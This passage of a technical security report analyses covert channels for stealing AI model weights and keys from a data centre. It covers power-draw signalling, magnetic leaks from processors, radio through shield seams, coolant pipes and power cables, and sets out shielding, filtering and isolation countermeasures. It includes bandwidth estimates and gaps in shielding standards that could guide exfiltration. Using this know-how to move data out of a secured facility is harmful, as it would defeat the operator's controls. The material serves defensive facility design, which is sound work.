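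A deliberate signal on that path would be slow. Cheerla notes that a single accelerator can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply holds the input current for one or two mains cycles, so the building's power draw can change only about once every 50 milliseconds. That is about 20 changes a second, or a bandwidth of 10 Hz. Even with a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, such a channel carries about 100 bit/s. It could leak a 256-bit key in three seconds but would need some 2,500 years to leak a terabyte of weights. The 10 Hz figure is rough, because faster variations exist on the wiring (Cheerla cites components at 49 and 71 Hz in a Meta facility).

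How well other machines hide a signal depends on how the signals add. When machines vary independently, their powers add, so 400 racks make 400 times the noise power of one. When machines vary in step, their amplitudes add, and the combined signal power grows with the square of their number. The earlier example of one compromised rack among 400 extends to M compromised racks, again assuming that every rack contributes equally at the receiver. The signal-to-noise ratio is M/(400 − M) if the compromised racks send the same data without aligning their waveforms, and M²/(400 − M) if the waveforms line up. The table gives the resulting ceilings for a 1 kHz channel.

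| Compromised racks | Waveforms not aligned | Waveforms aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 bit/s | 3.6 bit/s |
| 5 | 18 bit/s | 89 bit/s |
| 20 | 74 bit/s | 1,040 bit/s |
| 100 | 415 bit/s | 5,100 bit/s |

The middle column fits radio better. At 800 MHz a full wave lasts 1.25 nanoseconds, so aligning transmissions from different racks would require much finer timing than that, and they would align only at certain points in space. Fans also belong in the middle column, because each has its own phase. Power draw belongs in the right-hand column, because changes that take 50 milliseconds are easy to align and the building's wiring adds them up. With only 10 Hz of bandwidth, the rates are a hundred times lower than in the table, but 20 racks could still reach about 10 bit/s, enough to send a key in under half a minute.

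In a training job, the other racks aren't independent. Their swings are far larger than anything 20 racks could add, which ought to hide the signal, but much of that noise repeats from cycle to cycle, so a receiver can predict and subtract it. The irregular part is harder to remove. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz during the busy part of each cycle. These overlap the band a covert sender would use, but how much protection they give is unknown. Running a finished model may synchronize fewer servers and so produce smaller swings, which brings a hall closer to the independent case. Noise from independent racks helps against one compromised rack but much less against many.

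Grid rules are beginning to limit these swings, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. According to Cheerla, the US utility Southern Company limits variation in a facility's power to 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz and to 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz. Eighteen GB300 racks switching their entire load on and off would vary by about 2.4 MW, so a facility could comply with both limits and still leak a key. The capacitors that NVIDIA builds into its racks to cushion load swings could shrink such a signal before it reaches the building's wiring, depending on how the firmware controls them.

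## Shielding, from the server chassis to the whole building

Shielding blocks signals that travel through the air, including radio, light, most sound and, far less effectively, magnetic fields. It does not stop a training hall's power swings, which leave through the supply cables. Ordinary steel blocks radio so well that its thickness hardly matters. Joints limit how well a real shield works, so the choice between shielding 400 racks and shielding one hall depends mostly on the doors each option needs.

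### How a metal wall weakens a field

A conducting wall weakens a radio wave by reflecting part of it at the surface and absorbing part of the rest, as the wave drives currents in the metal that turn its energy into heat. Engineers calculate the two losses separately and add them in decibels.

Reflection comes from a mismatch of impedance, which for a wave is the ratio of its electric field to its magnetic field. A radio wave far from its source has an impedance of 377 ohms. At 800 MHz, the frequency of the memory-chip channel, the surface of a steel sheet has an impedance of about 0.03 ohms. The loss is roughly

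R = 20 log₁₀(Z_wave / 4Z_metal)

which comes to about 70 dB.

Absorption depends on the skin depth, the distance in which a field inside the metal falls to 37% of its strength:

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is the permeability, a measure of how easily the metal carries a magnetic field. A wave loses 8.7 dB for each skin depth δ it crosses, so a wall of thickness t absorbs 8.7 × t/δ dB.

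The table applies these formulas to a flat sheet of mild steel 3 mm thick. The first two rows are for a magnetic source one meter from the sheet and use a permeability 200 times that of air. Permeability varies several-fold among steels, so those values are rough. At 800 MHz the steel's magnetic response has largely disappeared, so the last row uses the permeability of air.

| Frequency | Skin depth | Absorption | Reflection |
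|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | 1.7 mm | 15 dB | Under 5 dB |
| 1 kHz | 0.42 mm | 62 dB | 13 dB |
| 800 MHz | 0.007 mm | 3,900 dB | 70 dB |

No instrument could measure a loss of 3,900 dB, so in practice nothing detectable comes through the metal itself. MIRI makes the same calculation for a 1 mm sheet and gets about 140 skin depths, which is still more than 1,200 dB.

The first row differs for two reasons. Skin depth grows as frequency falls, so a wall that is 450 skin depths thick at 800 MHz is less than two skin depths thick at 60 Hz. Reflection is also weak at 60 Hz. A field does not become a radio wave until it is about a sixth of a wavelength from its source, which at 60 Hz is some 800 km. Near the machine, the field from the varying current in a processor's supply wires is therefore almost purely magnetic. One meter away, its impedance is about 0.0005 ohms, only a few times that of the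 steel, so the steel reflects little of it.

### The magnetic fields that get through

Two experiments from Ben-Gurion University in Israel used this gap. In both, ordinary software varied the load on a computer's processor, which changed the current, and therefore the magnetic field, at frequencies below 50 Hz.

Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018), in *ODINI*, placed a magnetic sensor near desktop PCs and a server. The figure quoted earlier from MIRI's summary, 40 bit/s at 1.5 m through a metal cage, combines results from different tests. The PC sent 40 bit/s without errors at 5 cm, and at 20 cm the error rates were 20 to 30%. At 1 m the usable rate was 1 bit/s, with errors between 0 and 20% depending on the computer. The 1.5 m distance comes from a test of the server without a cage. In the cage test, one PC sent a single 4.7 Hz tone, which the sensor picked up 1 m away at 4.8 dB above the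 noise. The same PC's signal was about as strong at that distance without a cage (at 20 Hz), so the cage seems to have made almost no difference.

In the second experiment, described in *MAGNETO*, Guri, Daidakulov and Elovici (2018) used a phone as the receiver. They reached 5 bit/s without errors only when the phone was within 3 cm of the PC. At 12.5 cm they reached 0.2 bit/s, with 10% errors. Putting the phone in a Faraday bag, a pouch that blocks radio, lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by only 1.6 dB at 7 cm from the PC.

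*ODINI* and *MAGNETO* tested the same model of PC but report field strengths that differ by a factor of about a thousand. *ODINI* gives 0.99 millitesla at 10 cm, roughly twenty times the earth's field, while *MAGNETO* gives a signal of about 0.6 microtesla at 5 cm. *ODINI* probably has a unit error. The error would not affect its rates, distances or signal-to-noise ratios, but it makes its absolute field strengths a poor basis for sizing equipment.

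Guri and colleagues also calculated that closed metal cubes with walls 0.5 to 3 mm thick would reduce such fields by at most 5 dB below 50 Hz. This is less than the 15 dB in the table, partly because absorption falls at lower frequencies. At 4.7 Hz, the same 3 mm of steel absorbs only about 4 dB.

Mu-metal, a nickel-iron alloy with very high permeability, works differently. The field takes the easier route through the metal and passes around whatever is inside. For a steady field, a thin closed sphere of radius r weakens the field by a factor of

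S = 1 + (2/3) × μ_r × t / r

where μ_r is the permeability relative to air. A sphere of 1 m radius with a 1 mm wall and a μ_r of 20,000 gives a factor of 14, or 23 dB. With mild steel the same sphere gives about 1 dB. The radius in the denominator means that the same sheet does less around a larger space. At a radius of 20 m, even mu-metal gives only 4 dB, so a magnetic shield belongs close to the source.

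Guri and colleagues note that rooms shielded this way need several layers, weigh several tons and are expensive, and that low frequencies remain difficult to block even then. Mu-metal also loses permeability when bent or knocked, and it saturates in strong fields. Both problems are likely near a rack that technicians open often and that contains a bus bar rated for thousands of amperes.

Active field cancellation uses coils instead of metal shielding. Sensors measure the magnetic field, and a controller drives current through the coils to produce an equal and opposite one. Guri and colleagues list it as a countermeasure but give no figure for its performance. Cancellation works best near the sensors and on slowly changing fields, such as those this channel uses. In a hall with 400 racks, each with its own changing field, an operator would need many sets of coils, each also correcting for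 the fields of neighboring sets.

Neither measure seems worth the trouble across the reference hall, because the channel is slow and short-range. A sender at 1 bit/s needs more than four minutes to transmit a 256-bit key, compared with about six seconds at 40 bit/s. Even with a sensor a few centimeters from every rack, 400 racks each sending 40 bit/s would take 16 years to transmit a terabyte of weights. Higher currents and better sensors would raise these rates, but the bandwidth would remain narrow. The theoretical ceiling for the computers in *ODINI* was 30 to 300 bit/s.

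Distance also weakens the field more than metal does. The field of a small source falls with the cube of distance, so moving a sensor from 1 m to 10 m weakens the signal by 60 dB. The field of a long pair of supply conductors falls with the square of distance, so the same move weakens it by 40 dB. Keeping strangers ten meters from the racks therefore protects far better than a steel box. The remaining threat is that someone plants a sensor inside the hall and picks up keys at short range.

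### Seams, doors and slots

A 3 mm steel sheet absorbs thousands of decibels at radio frequencies, but specifications stop at 100 dB and many enclosures fall short of that because shields have gaps. Current has to flow across a shield's surface for the shield to work. A gap interrupts the current and radiates like an antenna. Its length matters far more than its width, so a hairline crack along the edge of a door can leak as much as a wide one.

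A common rule of thumb for a slot of length L, where λ is the wavelength and L is less than half of it, is

S = 20 log₁₀(λ / 2L)

At 800 MHz the wavelength is 37.5 cm. A slot 1 cm long limits the shield to about 25 dB, and a 19 cm slot makes it useless at that frequency. At 10 GHz, the same 1 cm slot leaves less than 4 dB. The slot formula ignores the depth of the joint, and overlapping metal does better than it predicts. Still, by that formula, 100 dB at 800 MHz would require slots no longer than two thousandths of a millimeter, which in practice means continuous metal contact along every edge. Builders achieve this by welding seams, clamping panels together and fitting springy conductive contacts around doors.

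Two rooms with a metal layer on every side can differ widely in how well they shield. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, a trade article in In Compliance, compares a room built to NSA 94-106 with one built to the intelligence community's ICD 705 guidance. The second had foil in its walls, plus several upgrades that ICD 705 doesn't normally call for: shielding on floor and ceiling, radio-tight doors, power filters and treated pipe openings. It still performed worse by 55 dB or more on average, and by up to 80 dB at some points. One pair of rooms is a small sample, and the second room's contract required only 10 to 30 dB. According to the article, the windows and the foil limited that room's performance. The foil reaches 100 dB between 100 MHz and about 1.5 GHz in its manufacturer's tests, but less outside that range. Construction adds leaks too, because the screws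 that hold the outer drywall pierce the foil, and the threaded rods that hang pipes and ducts from a ceiling can add hundreds or thousands of holes. The second room was tested before its outer drywall went up, so its performance would probably drop further afterward.

Doors are the hardest joint to shield because they have to keep opening. *In Compliance* magazine reports that no door on the market both meets NSA 94-106 for radio and blocks sound as well as ICD 705 normally requires. High-security locks also need modification to fit a radio-tight door, which voids their security rating. Builders solve this with two doors, one for radio and one for sound and locks, in a vestibule or a deepened frame. A heavy door that sags will open a slot along its edge. This is presumably why *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a model contract text for US military construction from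 the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications, lists tests for door load, sag and closing.

### What NSA 94-106 requires at each frequency

The requirement of 100 dB from 1 kHz upward applies to power filters. NSA sets the wall's requirement in a graph, and *In Compliance* confirms 100 dB at 10 GHz for the enclosure.

A tender on BidNet Direct, a site for public contracts, includes a similar schedule for a radio room of at most 13 by 17 feet. The figures in the right-hand column are that buyer's, not NSA's, but they show how much less shielding a purchaser requires against low-frequency magnetic fields.

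| Field | Frequencies at which NSA tests | Minimum in the tender |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1 kHz, 10 kHz, 100 kHz, 1 MHz | At 10 kHz, 55 dB; at 200 kHz, 90 dB; at 1 MHz, 100 dB |
| Electric | 1 kHz to 10 MHz, in steps of ten | Between 15 kHz and 100 MHz, 100 dB |
| Radio waves | 100 MHz, 400 MHz, 1 GHz, 10 GHz | Between 100 MHz and 1 GHz, and again at 10 GHz, 100 dB |

The lowest test frequency is 1 kHz, and both Ben-Gurion channels work below 50 Hz. An enclosure could therefore meet the specification without being tested at the frequencies they use. Requiring more attenuation at 1 kHz wouldn't help much. The maker of the shielded rack mentioned earlier lists 10 dB against magnetic fields at 1 kHz, far below the 75 dB that the formulas give for an unbroken 3 mm sheet. The rack's walls may be thinner or of another metal, but the doors and joints probably account for much of the difference.

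NSA records the lowest reading anywhere on an enclosure as its overall attenuation. This is the right convention here because a shield with 100 dB walls and one 40 dB door edge attenuates signals by only 40 dB for anyone standing near the door.

### Five places to put the shield

An operator can shield each server, each rack, each block of eight racks, the hall or the whole building. The table gives rough sizes for the reference hall with GB300 racks. It assumes compute trays of 45 by 80 by 4.5 cm and racks of 60 by 120 by 230 cm with a front and a back door. For the block of eight racks, it uses MIRI's estimate of 68 m² of panel and assumes two doors. The hall is 40 by 50 m and 5 m high, and the building is 60 by 80 m and 8 m high. The fifth column gives the total edge length of all the doors and lids.

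| Shield around | Number | Metal surface | Doors or lids | Edges that open | Heat inside each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | 7,200 | 6,000 m² | 7,200 | 18,000 m | Up to 7.5 kW |
| Rack | 400 | 3,900 m² | 800 | 4,600 m | 135 kW |
| Eight-rack unit | 50 | 3,400 m² | 100 | 600 m | 1.1 MW |
| Hall | 1 | 4,900 m² | 6 | 40 m | 54 MW |
| Building | 1 | 11,800 m² | 20 | 120 m | Over 54 MW |

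The amount of metal needed differs between these options by a factor of about 3.5, but the length of edge that opens differs by a factor of nearly 500. Smaller enclosures are much harder to keep tight because those edges determine how well the shielding works. If one door in a hundred seals badly, the operator of 400 shielded racks with two doors each would have about eight bad doors, while the operator of a shielded hall would most likely have none.

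Frequent hardware failures widen the gap. A technician who replaces a tray has to open the rack's shield for the length of the repair, and a sender in that rack could wait until then to transmit. At the 100,000 bit/s that the memory-chip channel reached through concrete, an hour with the door open would leak 45 megabytes. One such hour a day would take 61 years to leak a terabyte, so this is a problem for keys and source code more than for weights. With repairs every hour, some rack would nearly always be open, and leaking a terabyte would take two and a half years. Operators can shorten the exposure by shutting a rack down before they open it, though a hidden device with its own battery would keep working.

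A hall-level shield doesn't have this weakness if people enter through a vestibule with two radio-tight doors that never open together. Thiergart and colleagues already require interlocking double doors at every entrance to a Red Zone to stop people from slipping in behind an authorized visitor, but an operator would have to specify that the doors also be radio-tight.

Tray-level shields are the least attractive option. They would stay closed when a technician swaps a tray, but they mainly block radio between machines in the same rack, which the rack's own network already connects. Every tray also needs power, coolant and data connections, so shielding each one would multiply the number of openings.

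Larger shields leave more signals unchecked inside. With a shield around one rack, only machines within that rack can reach each other by radio. With a shield around eight racks, a hidden transmitter in one can reach the other seven. In a shielded hall, any rack can signal to any other, or to a receiver that a technician carries in and out. A shielded building also contains offices, loading docks, the control systems for power and cooling, and everyone who works there. These internal signals are useful to a thief only if something inside the shield has a way out, such as a camera or cooling controller linked to an outside network. A strong argument against shielding the whole building is that it encloses the most equipment with outside connections, requires more than twice as much metal as shielding the hall, and protects no additional weights.

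None of the five placements stops low-frequency magnetic fields, but the shield's walls block light and most airborne sound. MIRI estimates that a single metal panel reduces ultrasound by about 88 dB. Sound in the floor and pipes, and signals on power cables, pass through the shield's openings.

### Shielded racks against sheet metal around eight racks

The SL5 Standard and MIRI chose different options from the table. Thiergart and colleagues describe their shielded racks as another layer of defense inside the Red Zone's shield, or as a way to divide the space there. In the reference hall, such racks could require 800 doors that each maintain 100 dB of shielding.

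MIRI proposes enclosing each eight-rack unit in a sheet-metal box with at least five sides; the floor may need only metal sheets under the racks. Cables, coolant and air pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends, and more metal sheets between the racks block strong short-range signals. Panels of 1 mm steel weigh about 530 kg per unit, or 27 tonnes for the hall. MIRI doesn't aim for NSA-level attenuation because high airflow, heavy power cables and many optical links would make it complicated to reach. Jammers inside the box, which emit radio noise, and sensors that detect unexpected signals are meant to make up for the weaker shielding.

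How much a shield helps depends on where the receiver is. MIRI's formula multiplies the covert signal by the shield's attenuation and divides by the jamming power. This is correct when the jammer and the receiver are on the same side of the shield, as when a server in one box signals to a server in another box that has its own jammer. A thief's receiver outside the shield is a different case, because the shield weakens the jamming noise along with the signal.

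Suppose that, without a shield, a hidden transmitter's signal would arrive 30 dB above the natural background and the noise from a jammer in the same box 60 dB above it. If the box weakens both by 40 dB, the signal outside is 10 dB below the background and the jamming 20 dB above it. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about −30 dB, which allows up to 1.4 million bit/s over a gigahertz of bandwidth. Simply adding the decibels of shielding and jamming would give −70 dB and about 144 bit/s, ten thousand times lower, because it ignores the shield's effect on the jamming. Simple addition largely holds in MIRI's treaty case, where a cheating owner moves data between units. An operator guarding against theft would need either a tighter box or a noise source outside it.

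The SL5 racks avoid this problem because they don't depend on noise, but only if every door really delivers 100 dB. Combining a shielded hall with shielded unit boxes looks more practical. When a signal has to cross two shields, their losses roughly add, although waves reflecting inside a metal room are more likely to leak through gaps. A 60 dB hall with 40 dB boxes would approach 100 dB. According to In Compliance, doors become a serious construction problem at about 60 dB at 10 GHz, so neither layer would need to exceed that level. Opening a box for repairs would also leave the hall's 60 dB in place. The SL5 Standard still has open questions on attenuation and separation, which leave room for such a design in a later version, though no one appears to have tested it.

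### Sizes on the market and the heat inside

ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026) describes a modular room of clamped panels that the company lists as meeting or exceeding NSA 94-106. The company reports more than 10,000 installations worldwide and offers 36 standard configurations as well as custom designs. A second military template, from the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications, covers rooms under 50 m² that can be taken apart. An eight-rack unit with its aisles would fit within that limit, but the floor of the reference hall is 40 times larger. An eight-rack room is therefore close in size to what suppliers already build, while a hall-sized shield would be a custom project.

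Those figures cover size and attenuation but not heat. NSA sets no limit on heat and leaves the buyer to state the load from "equipment, lights and personnel". One eight-rack unit produces 1.1 MW in a floor area where a conventional shielded room might hold a few people and some test equipment. Liquid carries away about 940 kW of it, and the remaining 140 kW or so has to leave as warm air through vents that block radio signals. A unit of Vera Rubin racks would produce up to 1.9 MW, but since those racks have no fans, nearly all the heat could leave through pipes. An operator should ask a supplier for a room proven at the unit's heat load, with its attenuation measured while the cooling is running.

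## Power, coolant, air and fiber openings in a shield

A shielded room for a few people and some test equipment needs only a small air vent, a filtered power cable and perhaps a sprinkler pipe. The reference hall needs much larger openings. Its GB300 racks draw 54 MW, or about 65,000 amperes per phase on a three-phase 480-volt supply. At the higher of Lenovo's two coolant rates, nearly 1.2 cubic meters of water must enter and leave the hall every second. At 2.5 m/s, that takes about 60 pipes of 10 cm bore in each direction. Any one of these openings, if left untreated, could leak enough signal to cancel the benefit of a wall with 100 dB of attenuation.

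### Tubes too narrow for radio

A hole in a thin metal sheet leaks radio, but a hole that is much deeper than it is wide may not. A radio wave can travel down a metal tube only if it fits across the tube. In a round tube, the longest wave that fits has a wavelength of 1.71 times the diameter D. Dividing the speed of light by that wavelength gives the tube's cutoff frequency, with D in meters:

f_c = c / (1.71 D) ≈ 176 MHz / D

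Below the cutoff the wave can't travel, and its field dies away exponentially along the tube. Over a length L the loss in decibels is

A ≈ 32 × (L/D) × √(1 − (f/f_c)²)

Well below the cutoff, the square root is close to 1, so each diameter of length adds about 32 dB of loss. Engineers call a tube used this way a waveguide below cutoff. A naval engineering handbook republished by Integrated Publishing gives the same formulas in inches. The loss is so predictable that NIST lists such tubes among the standards for calibrating microwave attenuation.

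An empty 10 cm pipe has a cutoff frequency of 1.76 GHz. A 50 cm length attenuates a signal by 142 dB at 800 MHz, the frequency of the memory-chip channel, but by only about 40 dB at 1.7 GHz. A 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi signal passes through. A tube has to be narrower than 17.6 mm to be below cutoff at 10 GHz, and in practice narrower still, because attenuation falls to zero as the frequency approaches the cutoff.

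The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) turns these formulas into a building rule in *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), a model text for military construction contracts. The rule requires a cutoff frequency at least 1.5 times the highest frequency the shield has to stop, and a tube length of at least five diameters for 100 dB of attenuation. The table applies this rule to tubes full of air and tubes full of water.

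| Highest frequency to stop | Widest tube, air | Five diameters, air | Widest tube, water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz | 117 mm (USACE rounds to 100) | 59 cm | 13 mm |
| 3 GHz | 39 mm | 20 cm | 4.4 mm |
| 10 GHz | 11.7 mm | 6 cm | 1.3 mm |

Any metal running through the tube forms a pair with the tube wall, like the two conductors of a television cable, and such a pair has no cutoff frequency. USACE therefore bars wires from these tubes, as well as the metal strands that strengthen some fiber cables.

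### When the pipe is full of water

Radio waves travel about nine times slower in water than in air, so a wave of a given frequency is nine times shorter and fits into a pipe nine times narrower. Filling a 10 cm pipe with water lowers its cutoff from 1.76 GHz to about 200 MHz. *How to Select the Right Hydronic Waveguide Size*, an unsigned web guide, gives a similar drop for a one-inch pipe, from 6.92 GHz to about 770 MHz.

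Designers can easily miss that a coolant pipe could comply with USACE's contract text and still carry an 800 MHz signal through the wall. The formulas in *MIL-HDBK-419A*, the US military's handbook on grounding and shielding, hold only for air-filled tubes at least three diameters long. USACE applies its 100 mm limit to both fire mains and utility pipes, with no separate limit for pipes that stay full.

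The web guide leaves out absorption by the water, which helps the defender. At 25 °C, water absorbs roughly 25 dB per meter at 800 MHz, 90 dB per meter at 1.5 GHz and 220 dB per meter at 2.4 GHz. At 10 GHz, a few centimeters of water absorb 100 dB. In a 10 cm water-filled pipe, signals between about 200 MHz and 1 GHz can still get through, because the pipe is wide enough to carry them and the water absorbs little at those frequencies.

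An insert that splits the pipe into tubes 13 mm wide and 65 mm long closes this gap, because its cutoff when full of water is about 1.5 GHz. Above that frequency, two meters of unbroken metal pipe should absorb about 100 dB even when the water is warm. Together, the insert and pipe should cover the range up to 10 GHz without the 1.3 mm tubes in the table. These figures are only calculated, so a buyer should have the setup tested with the pipe full and the water at working temperature.

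Short inserts avoid most of the pressure loss that the web guide presents as the main drawback of narrow pipes. Friction grows with length divided by diameter, so a long run of 13 mm tubing would have about twelve times the friction of a 10 cm pipe of the same length. In an insert only five diameters long, the main loss comes from squeezing the water into the tubes and letting it spread out again. This loss is perhaps 4 kilopascals if the tube walls block a little over a third of the pipe. Pushing the hall's water through such inserts would take about 5 kW in each direction. Dirt is probably a bigger problem, because inserts in all 120 pipes would need strainers ahead of them and regular cleaning.

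### Air vents

A honeycomb vent is an array of waveguides. For shields that have to work up to 1 GHz, USACE allows cells up to 100 mm across the diagonal and requires them to be at least five times as deep. It limits the pressure drop to 0.01 inch of water, about 2.5 pascals, at an air speed of 1,000 feet per minute, or 5 m/s. (USACE's text gives the metric speed as 305 m/s, which is an error.) A shield that has to work up to 10 GHz needs cells of about 1 cm.

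Cooling the GB300 racks with air from outside the shield would require very large vents. Each rack puts about 17 kW into the air, or 7 MW for the whole hall. If the air warms by 15 °C, the hall needs about 380 m³ of air per second. At 5 m/s, this flow requires 75 m² of honeycomb for the incoming air and another 75 m² for the outgoing air, which together are more than half the area of one of the hall's long walls.

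A better arrangement keeps the air inside the shield and cools it there with water. The pipes then carry about 15% more heat, and the vents only have to supply fresh air for people. MIRI's eight-rack boxes could do the same, or use about 1.5 m² of honeycomb vent in each direction. Vera Rubin racks have no fans, so they mostly avoid the problem.

Honeycomb that blocks radio still lets light and ultrasound through, and a thin glass fiber would fit through any cell. Right-angle bends, like those in MIRI's proposed conduits, block the direct path for light, and MIRI estimates that each bend weakens ultrasound by 15 to 25 dB. Bends do less against radio above the cutoff frequency, because a metal duct guides the wave around the corner.

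### Sound and electricity in the coolant line

A metal pipe that passes through a shield without touching it acts as an antenna, picking up signals inside and radiating them outside. Builders prevent this by joining the pipe to the shield around its whole circumference, which diverts the current on the pipe's surface into the shield. USACE requires a continuous weld or braze and tells builders to change from plastic hose to metal pipe before the line reaches the shield.

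Grounding the pipe also removes most of the electrical channel through the coolant, for which MIRI estimated hundreds of kilobits per second. That estimate assumed a 2-meter column of water that never touches the grounded metal around it. Inside a bare grounded metal pipe, the voltage in the water must fall to zero at the wall, so it decays along the pipe like a radio wave below cutoff. The decay is about 42 dB per diameter, so by this calculation half a meter of bare 10 cm steel pipe would weaken the signal by more than 200 dB. A plastic lining would spoil this effect at low frequencies.

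Narrow tubes and grounding do not stop sound in the water. Sound can travel along a full pipe at any frequency, because the simplest sound wave only moves the water back and forth along the pipe. MIRI proposes breaking the water column by letting the coolant fall through air into a tank inside the enclosure. A transparent plastic tank would also expose a cable hidden in the coolant line, and MIRI would ground the water in the tank.

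The idea is physically sound but needs more engineering. A thick stream can fall a long way before it breaks into drops, so the tank would need a spray plate to break it up sooner. In a closed loop, water coming down from the rooftop coolers helps lift the water going up, and an open tank loses that help. With coolers 8 m above the tank, the pumps would have to supply about 90 kW more for the whole hall, under 0.2% of its power. Air in the water is a bigger problem because it brings oxygen, which corrodes metal, and probably microbes. The break therefore belongs in the building's water loop and not in the cleaner loop that feeds the racks.

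A simpler measure is a length of rubber hose, which interrupts the current in the pipe wall and weakens the sound traveling in the metal, but sound continues through the water. The hose also lets radio into the water, so it has to sit well inside the shield, with metal pipe between it and the wall.

These measures matter mostly against hidden hardware, so an operator who trusts the supply chain could stop at welded pipes and inserts.

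### Filtering tens of megawatts

A power filter uses coils in line with the cable, which resist fast changes in current, and capacitors between the cable and the grounded case, which give those changes an easy path to ground. The filter starts to take effect at its corner frequency. Far above that, each pair of coil and capacitor weakens a signal by a further 40 dB for every tenfold rise in frequency. Three pairs with a corner at 1 kHz would ideally weaken a 14 kHz signal by 137 dB and pass 60 Hz power almost unchanged. USACE recommends 100 dB from 14 kHz upward for secure communications sites.

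The corner frequency can't be much lower because the filter has to pass the mains current. MIRI puts the lowest practical limit at about ten times the mains frequency, and many commercial filters start higher. *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* (Currie, 2023), an article by a director of the filter maker MPE, gives the industry benchmark for mains filters as 100 dB of attenuation from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. With such filters in place, MIRI puts the remaining capacity of a unit's 64 cables at 640,000 to 4.3 million bit/s. A filter that met NSA's requirement of 100 dB from 1 kHz would reduce both figures by about a factor of ten.

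*PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) showed that software alone can use part of this band. A program varied a processor's load, and a probe clamped around the power cable measured the changes in current. With the probe on the computer's own cable, a desktop PC sent 1,000 bit/s and a server sent 100 bit/s without errors, but at 500 bit/s about a quarter of the server's bits were wrong. With the probe at the main electrical panel, where other equipment added noise, the PC reached only 10 bit/s, with 4% errors.

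All of these signals were below 24 kHz. Below 5 kHz, noise on the computer's cable caused error rates above 25%. A filter that starts at 1 kHz would therefore cover the whole band that worked in the experiment, while one that starts at 10 kHz would leave part of it open. Software inside a virtual machine could not signal above 7 kHz, so the 10 kHz filter would miss its signals entirely. Slow signals below 1 kHz would remain possible with either filter. Heavy computation on the same processor sharply raised the error rate, which suggests that a busy AI rack would be a poorer sender than an idle PC, but no one appears to have tested this.

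The drop from 1,000 to 10 bit/s also affects where to put the filters. Filtering every cable of every unit means 3,200 cables and at least 9,600 filters, because each conductor needs its own. If the hall instead had one shield and 20 separate supplies of 2.7 MW, each supply would carry about 3,250 amperes per phase, within the 4,800 amperes of MPE's largest filter, and 60 filters would be enough. By MIRI's method, the ceiling for the hall would fall from at least 32 million bit/s to at least 200,000 because there would be fewer cables. The noise of 20 racks on each supply should lower it further. Filters at the hall wall don't block signals between racks that share a supply. This matters in MIRI's treaty case but much less for preventing theft.

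Such large filters have costs of their own:

- USACE allows a voltage drop of up to 2% at full load. If resistance caused all of it, the filters would turn 1.1 MW into heat.
- The capacitors draw current even when the racks are idle. USACE allows up to 30% of the filter's rating. Because this current is out of step with the load's, it adds only about 4% to the total at full load, and extra coils can cancel much of it.
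- Some of that current flows to ground, where it can upset safety equipment. USACE warns that fire-alarm circuits with ground-fault indicators report a fault when they pass through a filter.
- For loads that distort the mains current, USACE tells designers to use filters at half their rating. If AI racks count as such loads, the hall needs 120 filters, and the capacitor current doubles as well.

A buyer also has to check how the maker tested the filter. A large current can magnetize a coil's core and remove much of the coil's effect, so a filter that performs well on a lightly loaded test bench may do much less in use. USACE distinguishes a series that makers test under load only from 100 kHz to 20 MHz from one that also meets its specification at full load below 100 kHz and weighs two to three times as much. Software signals lie below 24 kHz, and there is evidence of performance under load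 at those frequencies only for the heavier series. Above 1,000 amperes, USACE expects that an independent laboratory may have to test the filter.

### Batteries and motor-generators

No filter affects the slowest channel, the hall's total power draw, because it varies at a few hertz, far below 60 Hz. Stopping it requires energy storage between the racks and the grid. WBDG, a US guide to building design, mentions electrical isolation as an occasional extra protection against electromagnetic pulse, but the literature seems to contain no tests of it against covert signals, so the estimates here are based on how the equipment works.

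An ordinary uninterruptible power supply gives little protection against slow signals. It converts mains power to direct current and back, with a battery connected in between. While the mains is present, the battery stays full and the supply draws as much power as the racks use, so slow changes in their use reach the grid with hardly any loss.

A motor-generator breaks the electrical connection between the mains and the racks. A motor on the mains turns a generator that feeds the racks, and only the shaft joins them. But when the racks draw more power, the shaft slows slightly and the motor draws more from the mains. A set whose rotating parts store enough energy for two seconds at full power, and whose motor slows by 1% at full load, would smooth out changes faster than about 4 Hz and pass slower ones. Since the power-draw channel has a bandwidth of about 10 Hz, this machine would cut its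 rate by roughly half. A heavier flywheel would cut it further, but leaking a key takes so few bits that the gain would be small.

Two battery banks offer much stronger isolation if one feeds the racks while the other charges and a switch keeps them apart. An observer on the mains can see only how much energy each bank took. If the banks swap every 15 minutes and the observer can distinguish 100 levels of energy, each swap leaks at most 6.6 bits, and leaking a 256-bit key takes about 10 hours. Charging with a fixed amount of energy every time, and burning off the surplus, would remove this leak too. For the reference hall, each bank would need to hold at least 13.5 MWh, which is hard to justify for a channel that poses no threat to the weights. A few key-management machines drawing 5 kW would need two banks of 1.25 kWh, which is a modest purchase.

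### Fiber and the light inside it

Glass doesn't conduct electricity, so a fiber carries no radio signal out of a shield and needs no filter. The fiber passes through the shield in a narrow metal tube. A tube 5 mm wide and 25 mm long attenuates a 10 GHz signal by more than 100 dB, even if glass fills it completely. USACE recommends converting voice, data and alarm lines to fiber before they reach the shield.

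Light in a fiber can carry more than the intended data. According to MIRI, hidden hardware could add wavelengths that the operator doesn't monitor, or vary the light's timing or polarization. The remedy is to regenerate the signal at the shield boundary, where a receiver converts the light to electrical bits and a laser controlled by the operator retransmits them. Extra wavelengths and odd polarization end at the receiver because only the bits pass through. MIRI estimates that an eight-rack unit needs only a handful of fast transceivers for this when it runs finished models, but hundreds during training, when each unit constantly exchanges data with the others. With a hall-sized shield, only the links that leave the hall need regeneration.

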